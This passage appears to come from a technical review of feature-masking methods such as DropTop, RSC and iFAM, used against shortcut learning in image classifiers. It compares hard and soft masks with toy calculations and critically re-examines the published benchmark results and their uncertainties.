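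The formula also has little effect when n is small. With two selected positions, the stronger keeps half its value and the weaker is unchanged. With only one, the mask has no effect. In DropTop's transformer experiments, only about two of the four hidden tokens are top-ranked at the start, so this soft mask would hardly change the image.

### What a network learns from a weakened shortcut

Suppose that in the two-feature classifier the background has size 3, the shape has size 1, and the mask weakens the background by multiplying it by c at every training step. The weights on background and shape then grow in the ratio 3c to 1. At test time the background is back at its full size, so it contributes 3 × 3c = 9c times as much to the score as the shape does. If the mask halves the background, it still contributes 4.5 times as much as the shape. The shape contributes more only if c is below one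 ninth.

The table gives the score for the correct class on an image with the opposite background, after the same training time as in the original example. The sizes are reversed in the last column, so the mask weakens the shape.

| Share of the larger feature kept | Contributions at test time, larger to smaller | Score if the background is larger | Score if the shape is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
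| 100% (no mask) | 9 to 1 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 4.5 to 1 | −4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 to 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2% | 0.18 to 1 | 2.1 | −2.1 |
| 0% (hard mask) | 0 to 1 | 2.6 | −2.6 |

Halving the background makes it less dominant but does not improve the score on the opposite background. The loss stays higher for longer when the background is weaker, so both weights grow more, and the background's weight ends at 1.8 instead of 1.5.

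The last two columns mirror each other because a multiplier small enough to stop the classifier relying on a shortcut will also stop it relying on a core feature, if the mask selects that instead. Softening the mask reduces both the benefit and the harm, so it makes most sense when the mask often selects the wrong features.

### The case for weakening

One of the selected positions in the grid was on the bird and had the values 6 and 12. The hard mask erases them, so the network learns nothing from that position in this step. The soft mask halves them to 3 and 6, so the network can still learn that strong edges there go with birds.

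A soft mask also keeps the training inputs closer to the test inputs. The hard mask removes 32% of the total activation in the grid's first feature map, and the soft mask removes 14%. All of the removed activation is present again at test time, with no rescaling. Choe and Shim also leave this difference uncorrected in their localisation layer, as did earlier dropout-based methods for localisation.

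### The direct test

Kim and colleagues compared the two masks only in experience replay on Split CIFAR-10. The soft mask lowered average accuracy by a relative 1.1%, from 61.0% to about 60.3%. Forgetting rose from 37.6 ± 1.9 points to 40.4 ± 3.1 (± standard error over five runs). They conclude that excluding shortcut features is more effective than weakening them.

The evidence for this is thin. The difference in forgetting is 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.6 if the runs are independent. The difference in accuracy is 0.7 points, close to the standard error of the hard mask's result alone (0.6). Relative to no mask (55.4% accuracy and 39.9 points of forgetting), the soft mask kept about seven eighths of DropTop's gain in accuracy but none of its reduction in forgetting, although the forgetting result could easily be noise.

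The test images in Split CIFAR-10 also contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so a network could come to depend more on backgrounds and still score well. Kim and colleagues don't report the soft mask's results on their test sets with the cues removed.

The larger problem is that the two masks differ in strength as well as softness. At the same κ, the soft mask removes about half as much, so its slightly worse results could simply mean it was too weak. DropTop couldn't raise κ to make up for this because κ started at its upper limit.

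MaskTune offers a second comparison, in even less detail. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried soft masks with no threshold before choosing a hard cutoff, but they give no numbers for the soft masks. A mask with no threshold can affect the whole image, so this trial changed the mask's area as well as its softness.

Weakening may also work less well on pixels than on features. Grass at half brightness still looks like grass, and a network that has learned to cope with shadows may easily recognise it. However, a partly visible feature still affects the loss, which might reduce the forgetting that limits MaskTune to one epoch of fine-tuning. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues don't report whether soft masks allowed longer fine-tuning.

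### Separating softness from strength

Giving the soft mask more positions would be one way to match the strength of the hard mask. DropTop's soft formula removes as much in total from 103 positions, about 10% of the map, as a hard mask removes from 51. But the two masks would then cover different parts of the image, and the additional positions have lower activations.

A cleaner experiment would use the same 51 positions in both versions. One version would multiply the activation at each position by 0.5 at every step, and the other would remove it completely with probability 0.5. Both remove half of the selected activation on average, so the comparison would isolate the difference between weakening and removal. κ would have to stay fixed, and each version would need a control that applies the same treatment to 51 randomly chosen positions. The test images should include some without the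 shortcut.

If the true difference in forgetting were 2.8 points and the runs varied as much as in the test by Kim and colleagues, each version would need about 34 runs, not five, for the difference to reach two standard errors.

The two-feature classifier suggests that removing a feature on some steps would reduce shortcut reliance more than weakening it on every step. Halving the background at every step leaves it with 4.5 times the contribution of the shape. Hiding it completely on a random half of the steps leaves it with only about 1.5 times the shape's contribution after the same training time, and the score on the opposite background is −1.0 instead of −4.1. A halved background can still lower the loss, but when the background is missing, only the shape can, so the shape's weight keeps growing.

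More training widens the gap between the two versions. With random hiding, the shape eventually outweighs the background, while with constant halving the ratio stays at 4.5 to 1. But when the shape is the larger feature, random hiding eventually makes the background dominate, so hiding a feature only part of the time does not protect indefinitely against a wrong selection.

### Hiding completely, but less often

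Choe and Shim varied how often their layer hides the strongest region, which is the closest available evidence on intermittent removal. Their drop mask removes that region completely. When they don't apply it, they multiply the feature map by an importance map, which they get by passing each value of the activation map through a sigmoid to compress it to between zero and one. The importance map weakens features without removing them, but it weakens the weakest positions most rather than the strongest, so comparing it with the drop mask doesn't show what a weaker drop mask would do.

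The table gives their results on the 200 bird species for a VGG network with the layer in five places. The last column counts birds that the network both classified and located correctly, so it rises when the network responds to more of the bird.

| Steps with the drop mask | Classification accuracy | Named and located |
|---|---|---|
| Layer absent | 67.6% | 34.4% |
| 0% (importance map only) | 67.8% | 32.2% |
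| 25% | 69.0% | 48.0% |
| 50% | 64.9% | 49.3% |
| 75% | 62.3% | 49.7% |
| 100% | 57.4% | 44.1% |

Hiding the region in a quarter of the training steps gave almost all of the improvement in localisation, and classification accuracy was slightly higher than without the layer. Choe and Shim suggest that occasional masking reduces overfitting.

The importance map contributes little to this gain. With the drop mask used in 75% of the steps and the feature map left unchanged in the rest, the network correctly named and located 47.7% of birds, only two points less than with both components. With the importance map alone, used in a quarter of the steps, it managed 33.9%, slightly less than with no layer at all. So the gain came mostly from complete removal, which made the network respond to more of the bird and didn't have to happen at every step.

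RSC uses the same principle, applying its mask to a third of the images in each batch. For a new dataset, it therefore seems better to start by hiding features completely in some steps or images than by weakening them all the time. However, the evidence comes from localisation, and the bird species share similar backgrounds, so the network had little chance to switch to a background cue.

### Weakening and removal in transformers

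In a transformer, a mask can act on self-attention instead of on the features. For each token, self-attention computes a score for every token in the image. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses the weights to mix information from the tokens.

In *AttentionDrop*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of disturbing attention scores during training. The hard version takes the three to ten highest scores for each token and sets each to zero with a probability of 5% to 20%. The soft version replaces each score with a weighted average of that score and its neighbours. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.5% with the hard version, 94.3% with the soft version and 93.5% with ordinary dropout. The corresponding accuracies on CIFAR-100 were 75.3%, 75.1% and 74.2%.

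The hard version is ahead by 0.2 points both times, but Baig and colleagues give no error ranges, and neither test set removes a shortcut. The two versions are also less different than they sound, because setting a score to zero does not set its weight to zero. If a token has the scores 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 87%, 12% and 2%. Setting the highest score to zero lowers its weight to 11%, so some information still gets through. The blur is also mild, since even at the widest setting each score keeps 79% of its value and takes about 11% from each neighbour. The experiment therefore compares two weak disturbances with different targets, and provides little evidence about removing a shortcut.

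A token is blocked completely only if its score is set to minus infinity. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called iFAM. The first stage divides the whole image into object parts and background, using only class labels and general assumptions about what parts look like. The second stage classifies the image from the object tokens alone. iFAM keeps the regions it selects and removes the rest, which is the reverse of DropTop, and it does this at test time as well as in training.

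Aniraj and colleagues argue that masks usually leak background information in two ways. A soft mask gives every position some weight, so part of the background always remains. A mask applied near the end of the network comes too late, because the features at an object's position already contain information from its surroundings.

The ablation measures the two leaks separately. The table shows accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 bird species, on the same birds pasted onto misleading backgrounds (Waterbird200), and on the worst-performing group in MetaShift. The single-stage version applies a soft mask to late features.

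| Version | Ordinary birds | Misleading backgrounds | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, hard mask | 90.1% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Two stages, soft mask | 90.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Single stage | 89.1% | 76.0% | 75.5% |

Replacing the hard mask with a soft one lowers the score by 0.4 points on Waterbird200 and 2.3 on MetaShift, but raises it by half a point on ordinary photographs, where the background may be useful. Removing the second stage lowers the Waterbird200 and MetaShift scores by about 10 and 13 points. So where the mask is applied matters far more here than whether it is hard or soft. However, the comparison may understate the effect of softness, because training pushes the soft masks towards zero and one, which makes them nearly hard.

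Even a hard mask can leak information if it is applied late in the network, because the information may already have spread beyond the masked area. A network using object outlines from a supervised segmentation model scored 88.8% on Waterbird200 when it masked the background in the input, but 74.8% when it masked the background in late features. RSC has the same problem because it masks the last feature map. DropTop masks the first, when much less information has spread.

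The argument about leaks applies less directly to methods that switch the mask off at test time. In iFAM, any background that leaks through can influence the prediction. In DropTop, the whole background is visible at test time, and the mask affects the prediction only through what the network learned in training. A leak during training still encourages the network to use the background, as in the two-feature classifier, but a small one may do little harm.

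### Weakening when the selection is uncertain

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OFBD*, chose soft masks for a related problem. They study datasets in which some classes have many images and others very few. A class with only a few pictures may appear in front of much the same background in all of them, such as arctic foxes in snow, and the network then learns the snow. One part of their method gives each position u in the last feature map a background score B_u between zero and one, and multiplies the features there by

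1 − λB_u

With Chen and colleagues' setting of λ = 0.5, no position can lose more than half its value. A position with an average score keeps 75%, and positions one standard deviation to either side keep 63% and 87%. The score is low where activations differ strongly from their channel's average, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of the object. DropTop would probably treat many of the same positions as shortcuts and mask them.

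Weakening the background raised the accuracy of a strong baseline from 51.8% to 53.0% on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. Accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 training images rose from 33.1% to 35.9%.

Hard masks call for caution because the score is an imperfect guide to which positions are background. When Chen and colleagues compared it with estimated object outlines on a larger dataset, a random background position scored higher than a random object position about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A hard mask based on such a score would remove a good deal of the object.

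They also deleted positions in a trained network. Deleting the 20% with the highest background scores lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 56.7%, compared with 53.9% for a random 20% and 45.1% for the lowest-scoring 20%. Positions with high background scores are clearly less important, but deleting even those does some harm to a network that was trained with them.

Chen and colleagues didn't compare their soft mask with a hard one in training. They varied λ from 0.2 to 0.7, and accuracy stayed between 53.6% and 54.2%, with no clear trend above 0.5. They didn't try a value of 1, which would almost erase the positions with the highest scores.

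The other part of their method removes backgrounds completely. It keeps a rectangle that probably contains the object and replaces everything around it with pixels from another image. On the same baseline, this replacement alone raised accuracy by 1.5 points and the soft mask alone by 1.1. Together they added 2.4 points, so weakening background features kept most of its benefit when the network also trained on images with replaced backgrounds.

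## Does masking reduce reliance on backgrounds and local cues?

A network that relies less on backgrounds should lose less accuracy on images without them. Testing this requires comparing the accuracy gain on those images with the gain on ordinary photographs, because a network that has learned more in general will do better on both.

In the DropTop experiments, Kim and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-9's four two-class tasks and tested them on ordinary photographs, objects against a black background, and stylised photographs. They also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose test images contain the same shortcuts as the training images.

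### DropTop's results

DropTop is added to an existing continual-learning method, so Kim and colleagues ran five of these methods on a ResNet-18, each with and without DropTop. Experience replay and DER++ choose their stored images more or less at random. MIR replays the images whose loss would rise most after the next update, GSS stores images that produce varied gradients, and ASER replays images that help preserve the boundaries between known classes. The memory holds 500 images for ImageNet-9 and CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for CIFAR-100. Each result is an average over five runs with different random seeds.

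Kim and colleagues measure accuracy after each task and average the results. On ImageNet-9, random guessing among the classes seen so far would score 50%, 25%, 17% and 12.5% after the four tasks, or 26% on average. The table gives percentage accuracy without DropTop and then with it.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Object only | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 46.1 → 48.9 | 32.8 → 35.9 | 39.3 → 41.3 |
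| DER++ | 44.2 → 45.4 | 33.2 → 34.5 | 37.8 → 39.7 |
| MIR | 39.3 → 42.0 | 32.1 → 35.4 | 34.0 → 36.1 |
| GSS | 40.3 → 41.3 | 34.5 → 36.5 | 35.3 → 35.9 |
| ASER | 39.7 → 41.6 | 30.2 → 31.2 | 33.6 → 35.5 |
| Average | 41.9 → 43.8 | 32.6 → 34.7 | 36.0 → 37.7 |

Accuracy rose slightly in all 15 comparisons, and in all ten on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If the runs are independent, six of the ten gains on object-only and stylised images are more than twice their standard error.

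DropTop's headline accuracy gain of "up to 10.4%" is a relative figure for MIR on object-only images, where accuracy rose from 32.1% to 35.4%, or 3.3 points. The largest absolute gain was 5.6 points, for experience replay on CIFAR-10, where the shortcuts are still present at test time.

DropTop also reduced forgetting in 23 of the 25 comparisons. With experience replay on ordinary ImageNet-9 photographs, forgetting fell from 55.8 to 44.0 points. The exceptions were experience replay on object-only images, where forgetting rose from 45.0 to 47.8, and GSS on CIFAR-100, where it rose from 27.9 to 28.4. Both increases are smaller than their standard errors. A network can also forget more because it learned more at first.

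Kim and colleagues repeated the test with L2P and DualPrompt, two methods that start from a pretrained ViT-B/16. Instead of retraining the whole network, both methods learn prompts, which are small sets of extra vectors that steer a transformer. The table again gives accuracy without and with DropTop.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | Object only | Stylised |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 95.3 → 97.1 | 91.0 → 92.9 | 87.7 → 89.7 |
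| DualPrompt | 96.1 → 97.5 | 90.8 → 93.5 | 86.3 → 89.9 |

Forgetting fell more sharply here. The reported reduction of "up to 63.2%" is DualPrompt's drop in forgetting from 9.9 to 3.7 points on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-100, however, DropTop lowered DualPrompt's average accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7% and raised its accuracy after the last task by half a point, with both changes within the noise.

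Even without DropTop, the pretrained networks lost only four or five points when the background was missing, about half as much as the ResNet-18. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that feature extractors trained on clean data push the final layers towards core features. Pretraining may have a similar effect here, though large photograph collections also contain plenty of shortcuts.

### Did the networks depend less on backgrounds?

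Kim and colleagues say that DropTop helps more when the test images lack the shortcut. For backgrounds, this is true in relative terms, with an average improvement of 6.6% on object-only images and about 4.6% on ordinary ones. But object-only accuracy starts lower, so the same gain in points is a larger percentage improvement. The five replay methods gained 2.1 points on object-only images, 1.9 on ordinary photographs and 1.7 on stylised ones.

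Removing the background lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on average without DropTop and by 9.1 points with it. Scrambling the texture lowered it by 5.9 points without DropTop and 6.1 with it. By this measure, DropTop made the networks better at recognising objects in general, but they still depended on backgrounds and texture about as much as before.

The results look more favourable when measured as accuracy above chance. On object-only images, the networks without DropTop scored 6.5 points above guessing, which is 41% of their margin on ordinary photographs. With DropTop, the share was 49%. For stylised images, it rose from 63% to 66%. When a network is this close to guessing, equal gains in points probably understate the improvement on the harder test, so DropTop may modestly reduce reliance on backgrounds. But the gains on the two tests differ by only 0.2 points, well within the noise.

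DualPrompt looks better in this respect. With masking, removing backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points instead of 5.3, and scrambling textures lowered it by 7.6 instead of 9.8. L2P's losses hardly changed. Both methods were already above 95% on ordinary photographs, so they had little room to improve there, which could explain some of the reduction in DualPrompt's losses.

Black backgrounds also make the test harder to interpret. A network that never saw them in training may fail because the picture looks strange, not because the background cue is gone. The Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images of ImageNet-9 avoid this problem because both have pasted backgrounds and differ only in whether the background matches the class. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained on Mixed-Same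 and tested on Mixed-Rand. Ordinary training reached 71.9%, and the paper's own method, which adds an adversarial perturbation shared by all images of a domain, reached 72.6%. DropTop's tests don't compare Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand, but MaskTune's do, and the background gap shrank by less than two points.

### Texture is not the same as an object part

Kim and colleagues use the stylised images to test for reliance on local cues, but a stylised dog still has legs, so a network that recognises dogs by the shape of their legs could score just as well as before. The test therefore measures reliance on texture, not whether a network looks only at the legs, which is the example that motivates DropTop.

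The evidence on object parts consists of activation maps from Kim and colleagues, which show a leopard and a fish at several stages of training. With experience replay alone, the strongest responses stay on part of the leopard's face or on the fish's eye, whereas with DropTop they spread over the body. In another pair of maps, the responses move from the grass to the dog. These are a few selected images, and the maps don't directly measure what determines the prediction.

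People can also read such maps in opposite ways. Kim, Park and colleagues (2021), a different team from DropTop's, compared their method, *SelfReg*, with RSC on pictures of giraffes. They counted their network's response to the long neck as a success and the lack of that response in RSC's network as a failure. But RSC is meant to stop a network from depending on the neck alone. In Schmidt's maps for DivCAM, the shift from neck to torso was the intended result.

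A better test would be to cover one part of the animal at a time, such as the legs, head or tail, and measure how far accuracy falls. If the network has learned the whole animal, accuracy should fall a little each time, but if it depends on the legs, accuracy should fall sharply when they are covered and barely change otherwise.

### Targeting or regularisation?

Kim and colleagues compared DropTop with random dropping and with a version that hides top-ranked positions without adjusting κ, to separate the effect of targeting from that of regularisation. This comparison leaves out networks trained without dropping, but the main results include them. All figures below are averages over the five replay methods. The ordinary tests are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-9, and the cue-removed tests are the object-only and stylised images.

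| What the mask hides | Ordinary tests | Cue-removed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.8% | 34.3% |
| Random positions | 39.9% | 33.6% |
| Top-ranked positions, fixed κ | 40.9% | 35.8% |
| Top-ranked positions, adaptive κ | 41.7% | 36.4% |

On average, random dropping did not change accuracy on the ordinary tests and slightly lowered it on the cue-removed tests. On the cue-removed tests, it raised accuracy by about two points with experience replay and lowered it by 0.2 to 2.7 points with the other four methods. So regularisation may explain much of DropTop's gain with experience replay, the method with the largest gains overall, but it can't explain the gains with the other four.

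The fixed top-ranked mask beat the random one by 1.0 point on ordinary tests and by 2.2 points on the cue-removed tests. Its lead on the cue-removed tests held for all five methods, ranging from 0.2 to 4.3 points. These results are the best evidence in the paper that the ranking identifies shortcuts at least some of the time. If the mask only improved learning in general, there would be no particular reason to expect a larger gain when the cues are missing.

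Adjusting κ, by contrast, added more on ordinary tests (0.9 points) than on the cue-removed ones (0.6 points). The 0.6 is doubtful because the ablation lists experience replay with full DropTop at 39.4%, while the main results for the same two tests average 38.6%. With the lower figure, DropTop's average is 36.2% and the benefit of adjusting κ is 0.4 points.

Nearly all of the adaptive mask's advantage comes from GSS, where accuracy rose from 32.4% with a fixed κ to 36.2% with an adaptive one. For DER++ and MIR, the fixed mask was better by 0.8 or 0.9 points. For experience replay, which mask did better depends on which of the two adaptive figures is correct. Without GSS, the fixed mask averages 36.7% and the adaptive one 36.2% or 36.4%. Kim and colleagues give no error ranges for the ablation, so none of these differences is strong evidence. Still, the fixed mask seems to provide most of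 the benefit in the cases that matter for shortcuts.

ASER gained the least from DropTop, 1.3 points on average compared with 2.9 for experience replay. Kim and colleagues suggest that ASER's more varied memory already protects it from shortcuts. Another possible reason is that ASER and GSS receive a weaker form of DropTop, because their low starting κ means most of the hidden positions are chosen at random.

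### The same control on forged faces

The evidence for random masks is stronger in a test outside continual learning. In *Learning to Mask*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell real faces from forged ones. Such detectors tend to learn the marks left by one forgery method, a shortcut that makes them miss forgeries made by other methods.

Fei and colleagues use two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher, which ends in a small transformer, classifies the face as real or fake, and its self-attention ranks positions by their influence on the decision. The mask hides the top 25% of positions in the student's last feature map, and the student has to classify the face from the rest. Fei and colleagues compared this with hiding a random 25% and with hiding the 25% that received the least attention. The scores are AUC values in per cent. AUC is the chance that the network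 gives a random fake face a higher fake score than a random real one, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the mask hides | FaceForensics++ | WildDeepfake | CelebDF (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most attended positions | 98.59 | 86.70 | 81.41 |
| Random positions | 99.04 | 87.44 | 80.95 |
| Least attended positions | 99.10 | 87.32 | 77.48 |

Hiding the most attended features gives the lowest score in the first two columns, where the test faces come from the same dataset as the training faces, but the highest score on the unseen dataset. We would expect this if the mask hides shortcuts, since these help the classifier on the dataset it was trained on but mislead it on others.

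But targeted masking beat random masking on CelebDF by less than half a point, and Fei and colleagues report no error ranges. Their system also uses mixup, which blends the features of pairs of training images. Removing mixup lowered the CelebDF score from 81.41 to 80.04, about three times as much as replacing the targeted mask with a random one.

The larger difference, 3.5 points, is between random masks and masks on the least attended features. A random 25% mask hides each strongly attended position in about a quarter of the training steps, while a mask on the least attended positions never hides one. Hiding strong features some of the time may be enough, as it was in Choe and Shim's localisation layer. Alternatively, hiding weakly attended features may do harm because they are the ones that carry over to new forgeries.

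The comparison doesn't include an unmasked student, which would help to decide between these explanations. Fei and colleagues quote 65.30 for a standard network of the same type, but that figure comes from another paper, in which the network was trained on four forgery methods instead of one. The 16-point difference therefore can't be attributed to masking.

*Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) supports extensive masking in deepfake detection. It suppresses neurons tied to particular forgery methods. Its ablation compares eight suppression ratios from 1/128 to 1, using networks trained on three kinds of forgery and tested on four datasets. The best ratio was always between a quarter and a half. At a ratio of 1, accuracy fell, probably because the mask also covered neurons that are useful for all forgeries. Suppressing the chosen neurons more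 strongly gave steadily better results, which fits the case for removing features completely. But the ablation varies only how much is suppressed and how strongly, so it doesn't show whether the gains come from targeting these neurons or from regularisation.

*CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) does use the right controls. It compares cutting out high-saliency, low-saliency and random regions of malware images, covering 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each image, and adds the cut-out copies to the training set alongside the originals. But it aims to improve accuracy on the original distribution and takes its test images from that distribution, so its results can show whether targeted masks are better regularisers, but not whether they reduce reliance on shortcuts.

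*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) proposes another way to choose the region, arguing that class activation maps may be too diffuse or may not reflect the network's decision faithfully. Its method searches for a compact region that changes the prediction when altered, then trains on images with that region altered. DropTop's ranking by activation doesn't measure this effect on the prediction.

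### Independent checks of RSC

Other teams have found it hard to reproduce RSC's published average of 85.15% on PACS. Schmidt ran the official code five times for each test style and got an average of 83.12%. Even the best run for each style gives an average of only 84.2%.

On sketches, Schmidt's average of 80.79% nearly matched the published 80.85%. On photographs, art and cartoons, it was between 2.3 and 3.0 points lower than the published figures.

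*SelfReg* also retrained the baseline, with 20 runs for each method and test style, which makes it the most informative of the checks.

| Test style | Ordinary training | RSC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 95.66% | 94.56% | −1.1 |
| Art | 79.89% | 79.88% | 0.0 |
| Cartoon | 75.61% | 76.87% | +1.3 |
| Sketch | 73.33% | 77.11% | +3.8 |
| Average | 81.12% | 82.10% | +1.0 |

The gain on sketches is more than four times its standard error, so RSC seems to have a real effect there. The average gain is one point, compared with 5.2 in the original paper. About three quarters of the difference comes from RSC scoring lower than published, and the rest from ordinary training scoring higher.

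DomainBed, a public testbed for domain generalisation, gives a less favourable result. It runs every method with the same network and the same procedure for choosing settings. Xin and colleagues report that, across six datasets, RSC averages 70.6% and ordinary training 70.9%. *SelfReg* adds a seventh dataset and lists 66.1% for RSC and 66.6% for ordinary training, while Schmidt covers five and lists 62.7% and 63.3%. The RSC figures for the shared datasets are identical, so all three sources report a single set of runs rather than three separate failures to replicate.

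| Dataset | Ordinary training | RSC |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.5% | 77.1% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 85.2% |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 66.5% | 65.5% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 46.1% | 46.6% |
| DomainNet (345 classes in six styles) | 40.9% | 38.9% |

Terra Incognita is the closest of these to a test of backgrounds. Each camera stays in one place, so its photos all share the same background, and the test photos come from a camera in a new place. RSC's half-point lead is smaller than the uncertainty of either figure.

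In the hardest of the three Coloured MNIST tests, the digit's colour usually indicates the wrong class, and ordinary training scores about 10%, far below chance. RSC's average over the three tests is almost the same as ordinary training's, so RSC probably fails in the same way. This is disappointing because its channel masks could in principle hide a colour wherever it appears.

### What tuning can explain

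The learning rate, length of training and mask size can affect the results more than the method does. Huang and colleagues tuned these settings for RSC on the test styles. DomainBed usually holds back a fifth of the images from each training style instead, and picks the settings that do best on those images.

DomainBed's rule is fairer, but it puts any method that removes shortcuts at a disadvantage. Suppose a certain kind of background predicts the class in all the training styles but not in the test style. Settings that make the network ignore this background will lower its accuracy on the held-back images, which come from the training styles. The search will then select settings with weaker masks, or masks that miss the shortcut, over settings that might have done best on the test style.

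Schmidt trained a variant of DivCAM that masks more images as training proceeds, using 25 random combinations of settings on PACS. Choosing among them by accuracy on the training styles gave 82.1%, and choosing by accuracy on the test style gave 83.5%. The variant reached 84.1% when tuned outside DomainBed on the official data split. Accuracy with the same masking method therefore varied by two points depending on how Schmidt set up and selected the networks, which is twice RSC's gain in the *SelfReg* runs.

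Selection can't be the whole explanation, though. Schmidt also lists DomainBed results with settings chosen on the test domain, which should remove the handicap, but RSC still trails ordinary training. RSC's average over five datasets rises from 62.7% to 64.3%, while that of ordinary training rises from 63.3% to 65.0%. DivCAM, which ranks positions better than RSC does, roughly matches ordinary training under the first selection rule (63.4% against 63.3%) and is slightly behind under the second (64.6% against 65.0%).

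So the more likely explanation is that careful tuning also improves ordinary training, leaving less for masks to add. *SelfReg*'s baseline was 1.2 points above the one in the original RSC paper. Schmidt found that adjusting the learning-rate schedule often helped more than switching to a better algorithm. DomainBed uses no learning-rate schedule by default, which may put RSC at a disadvantage because a fixed procedure can suit some methods better than others.

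DropTop's experiments may have the same problem. Kim and colleagues took the settings of the unmasked methods from earlier papers, where other teams had tuned them on the same kind of task. They chose DropTop's starting κ, total drop ratio, step factor and alternation period by comparing accuracy in their own experiments, but didn't retune the unmasked methods in this way. A gain of two points is small enough for this difference to matter. The comparison with the fixed and random masks in the ablation is safer, because those masks probably shared most of DropTop's settings.

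### Where RSC still beats ordinary training

The main comparison by Xin and colleagues is more favourable to RSC than the DomainBed averages are. It covers four datasets and 18 methods, and most of the figures for older methods come from an earlier benchmark. The networks are ResNet-18s on every dataset except Coloured MNIST.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | RSC |
|---|---|---|
| NICO | 72.1 ± 1.6% | 74.3 ± 1.9% |
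| PACS | 81.5 ± 0.0% | 82.8 ± 0.4% |
| Terra Incognita | 42.6 ± 0.9% | 43.6 ± 0.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 58.5 ± 0.3% | 58.5 ± 0.5% |

RSC has the highest score of all 18 methods on the first three datasets. NICO is the most relevant of these because its images show objects in different contexts, such as cats on grass, and the test contexts are absent from training. RSC does much worse than the best methods on Coloured MNIST, where the link between shortcut and label changes. Xin and colleagues write that this is true of datasets with such a change, but NICO belongs to the same category, and RSC has the highest score there.

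The NICO test also avoids the selection problem because it chooses settings on separate images from another context, where relying on grass doesn't help a network. But the lead over ordinary training is 2.2 points, with an uncertainty of about the same size, so the result needs more runs. On PACS and Terra Incognita, settings were chosen on the training domains and RSC was still about a point ahead, so the selection rule alone doesn't determine the outcome.

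The choice of dataset may matter as much. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) cites earlier findings that ordinary training can be surprisingly robust with enough tuning. It therefore requires that ordinary training fail on a benchmark before the benchmark is used to rank remedies. Rotated MNIST doesn't meet this condition, because ordinary training scores 98% on it, and including it in an average only makes the methods look more alike. The sketches in PACS come closer. In the *SelfReg* runs, ordinary training was more than 20 points worse on sketches than on photographs, and RSC also helped most on sketches.

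## When is the strongest feature not the shortcut?

Masking raises accuracy on some test sets and barely changes it on others. One likely reason is that the strongest feature is a shortcut in some datasets and part of the object in others. DropTop is useful for examining this because Kim and colleagues state their assumption as a formula.

### What DropTop assumes

In their definitions, a feature f is one entry in the network's final feature vector. A shortcut feature s and a non-shortcut feature n satisfy

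shortcut: E_seen|f_s(x)| ≥ ρ and E_unseen|f_s(x)| ≥ ε

non-shortcut: E_seen|f_n(x)| ≥ ρ and E_unseen|f_n(x)| < ε

E_seen is the average over images from the training classes, E_unseen is the average over images from classes the network has not yet seen, and ρ and ε are thresholds. Neither definition makes shortcuts the stronger features, so DropTop needs a separate inequality:

average of E_seen|f_s(x)| over shortcut features > average of E_seen|f_n(x)| over non-shortcut features

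Kim and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues and *Gradient Starvation* for the inequality but don't measure the two averages themselves.

Even if the inequality is true, the strongest feature may not be a shortcut, because the inequality compares averages. Suppose three shortcut features have activations of 5, 5 and 5, and three core features have activations of 9, 2 and 1. The shortcuts have the higher average (5 against 4), but the strongest feature is a core feature. The inequality also concerns entries of the final feature vector, whereas DropTop hides positions in the first feature map. A channel can have a high average because it responds weakly everywhere, and then no position stands out.

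The definition of a shortcut is also unusually broad. A channel that responds to fur counts as a shortcut because it will respond to many animals the network hasn't seen, even if it helps the network recognise them. A channel that responds to sky would not count if none of the later classes appeared in front of sky.

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring this with their histograms for ImageNet-9. Background makes up a large part of the top-ranked positions in one histogram and a small part in another, which they think may reflect successful debiasing. They accept that the strongest features include both shortcuts and other features, and expect only that shortcuts will dominate. The histograms can't test this for local cues such as a dog's legs, which are part of the object, not the background.

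Indirect evidence is also mixed. Hiding the top-ranked positions worked better than hiding random ones on DropTop's tests with the cue removed, so the top-ranked positions must include some shortcuts. But when Noohdani and colleagues compared saliency, the digit (the shortcut) was stronger in Dominoes, while the bird (the intended feature) was stronger in Waterbirds. The assumption that the strongest feature is the shortcut can fail in several ways, and it seems safest to treat it as specific to a particular dataset and network.

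### The object has the strongest response

Some methods assume the opposite of DropTop. *FocusedDropout for Convolutional Neural Network* (2021) builds on the observation that highly activated units often correspond to the object being classified. It finds the area where the channel with the highest average activation responds most, and keeps only that area in every channel. DropTop would mask much of what FocusedDropout keeps, yet both methods improved accuracy in their own experiments. Higher accuracy after masking is therefore weak evidence about whether the strongest features are shortcuts.

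A more recent method strengthens the most attended regions of a transformer. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, compute the usual softmax weights A⁺ from the attention scores, and a second set A⁻ from the same scores with their signs reversed. A⁻ is largest for the tokens with the lowest scores. The new weight is

max(A⁺ − αA⁻, 10⁻¹⁰)

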